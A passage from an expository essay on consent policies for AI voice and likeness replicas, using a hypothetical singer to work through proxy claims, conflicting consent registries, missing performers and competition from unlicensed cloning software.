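| She refuses | Pass | Stop | Stop |
| She approves the script | Pass | Pass | Pass |

On the first view, nothing after the contract matters. The other two differ only in the second row, where the manager has instructions that fit. A service that used the four levels would follow the third view there, but would still notify Ines and stop if she objected.

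Asking Ines may also increase her payment. Suppose she would accept 30,000 but not 15,000. If the service refuses to proceed without her consent, the fund can offer her another 15,000 and still make 30,000 instead of nothing. Ines agrees, the advertisement goes ahead, and the car maker pays the same. The fund therefore has a reason to oppose notifying her even if it expects her to say yes.

If she agrees, the license should cover this script, this car maker and a fixed period. The fund would have to ask again before it sold the same voice to an airline.

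### False claims and people nobody can find

Strict checks stop some honest people. Suppose 1,000 people claim to represent someone and 20 of them are lying. A check that catches 90 percent of the liars and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the others will stop 18 liars and 49 genuine representatives. Those 49 need a quick way to appeal to a human reviewer, or the families with the fewest documents will lose out.

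Services should check a proxy's motives as well as their identity. A consultation paper quoted in ALRC's *Deceased individuals* warned that some requests for information about the dead may have nothing to do with the dead person's interests. The same is true of requests for replicas, even when they come from a genuine heir. A service can't observe motives directly, but it can ask what the heir will be paid.

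Registry entries can also conflict. An agent might list Ines under HAND ID, an older identification system for people who want to license their likenesses, while her own entry in the Human Consent Registry is red. Venable counts several more competing systems for AI permissions. If two entries conflict, the service should ask her and generate nothing until she answers.

Some people can't answer a request for consent, but their absence rarely makes a film impossible. If a studio wants to dub an old film in the original cast's voices and can't get consent for one of them, it can hire another actor for that voice, as studios have always done for dubbing. The result may be less charming. A service could be more lenient with a restoration that repairs words the missing actor actually spoke, since it isn't giving her anything new to say.

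### Competing with services that ask nobody

A service that checks consent carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't. Someone who wants Ines to sing at his wedding can download software and a song without ever seeing a consent form. If strict services drive people like him away, they might leave singers worse off.

Suppose 100 customers want to copy a singer's voice, and she would approve 40 of the requests and refuse 60. A service that accepts the record company's rights as sufficient makes all 100 replicas, including the 60 she doesn't want, while a service that asks her first makes only the 40. If a quarter of the refused customers then use unlicensed software, there are 15 unwanted replicas instead of 60. But the unlicensed ones may be worse, because nobody labels them or limits the lyrics. If each does four times as much harm as a licensed one, the 15 do as much harm as the 60,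 and asking her first gains her only control over the 40 she approved.

Strict consent checks work best for commercial uses, because commercial customers are less likely to leave for a service without them. A car maker has lawyers and can't hide an advertisement, so it will rarely turn to an unlicensed clone. A wedding guest has little to fear from using one and is more likely to leave. Commercial uses are also where rights holders have the most to gain by not asking the person copied.

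Delay may do more damage than refusal. If the person copied would have approved 40 customers, but 10 of them get tired of waiting and use other software, she loses 10 fees. She can prevent this by writing down in advance what she allows, so that a service can approve those requests immediately. Some services don't ask anyone for consent, but their songs and videos still have to be uploaded somewhere. A platform that searches uploads for her face or voice can find a replica even if its maker never checked a registry.
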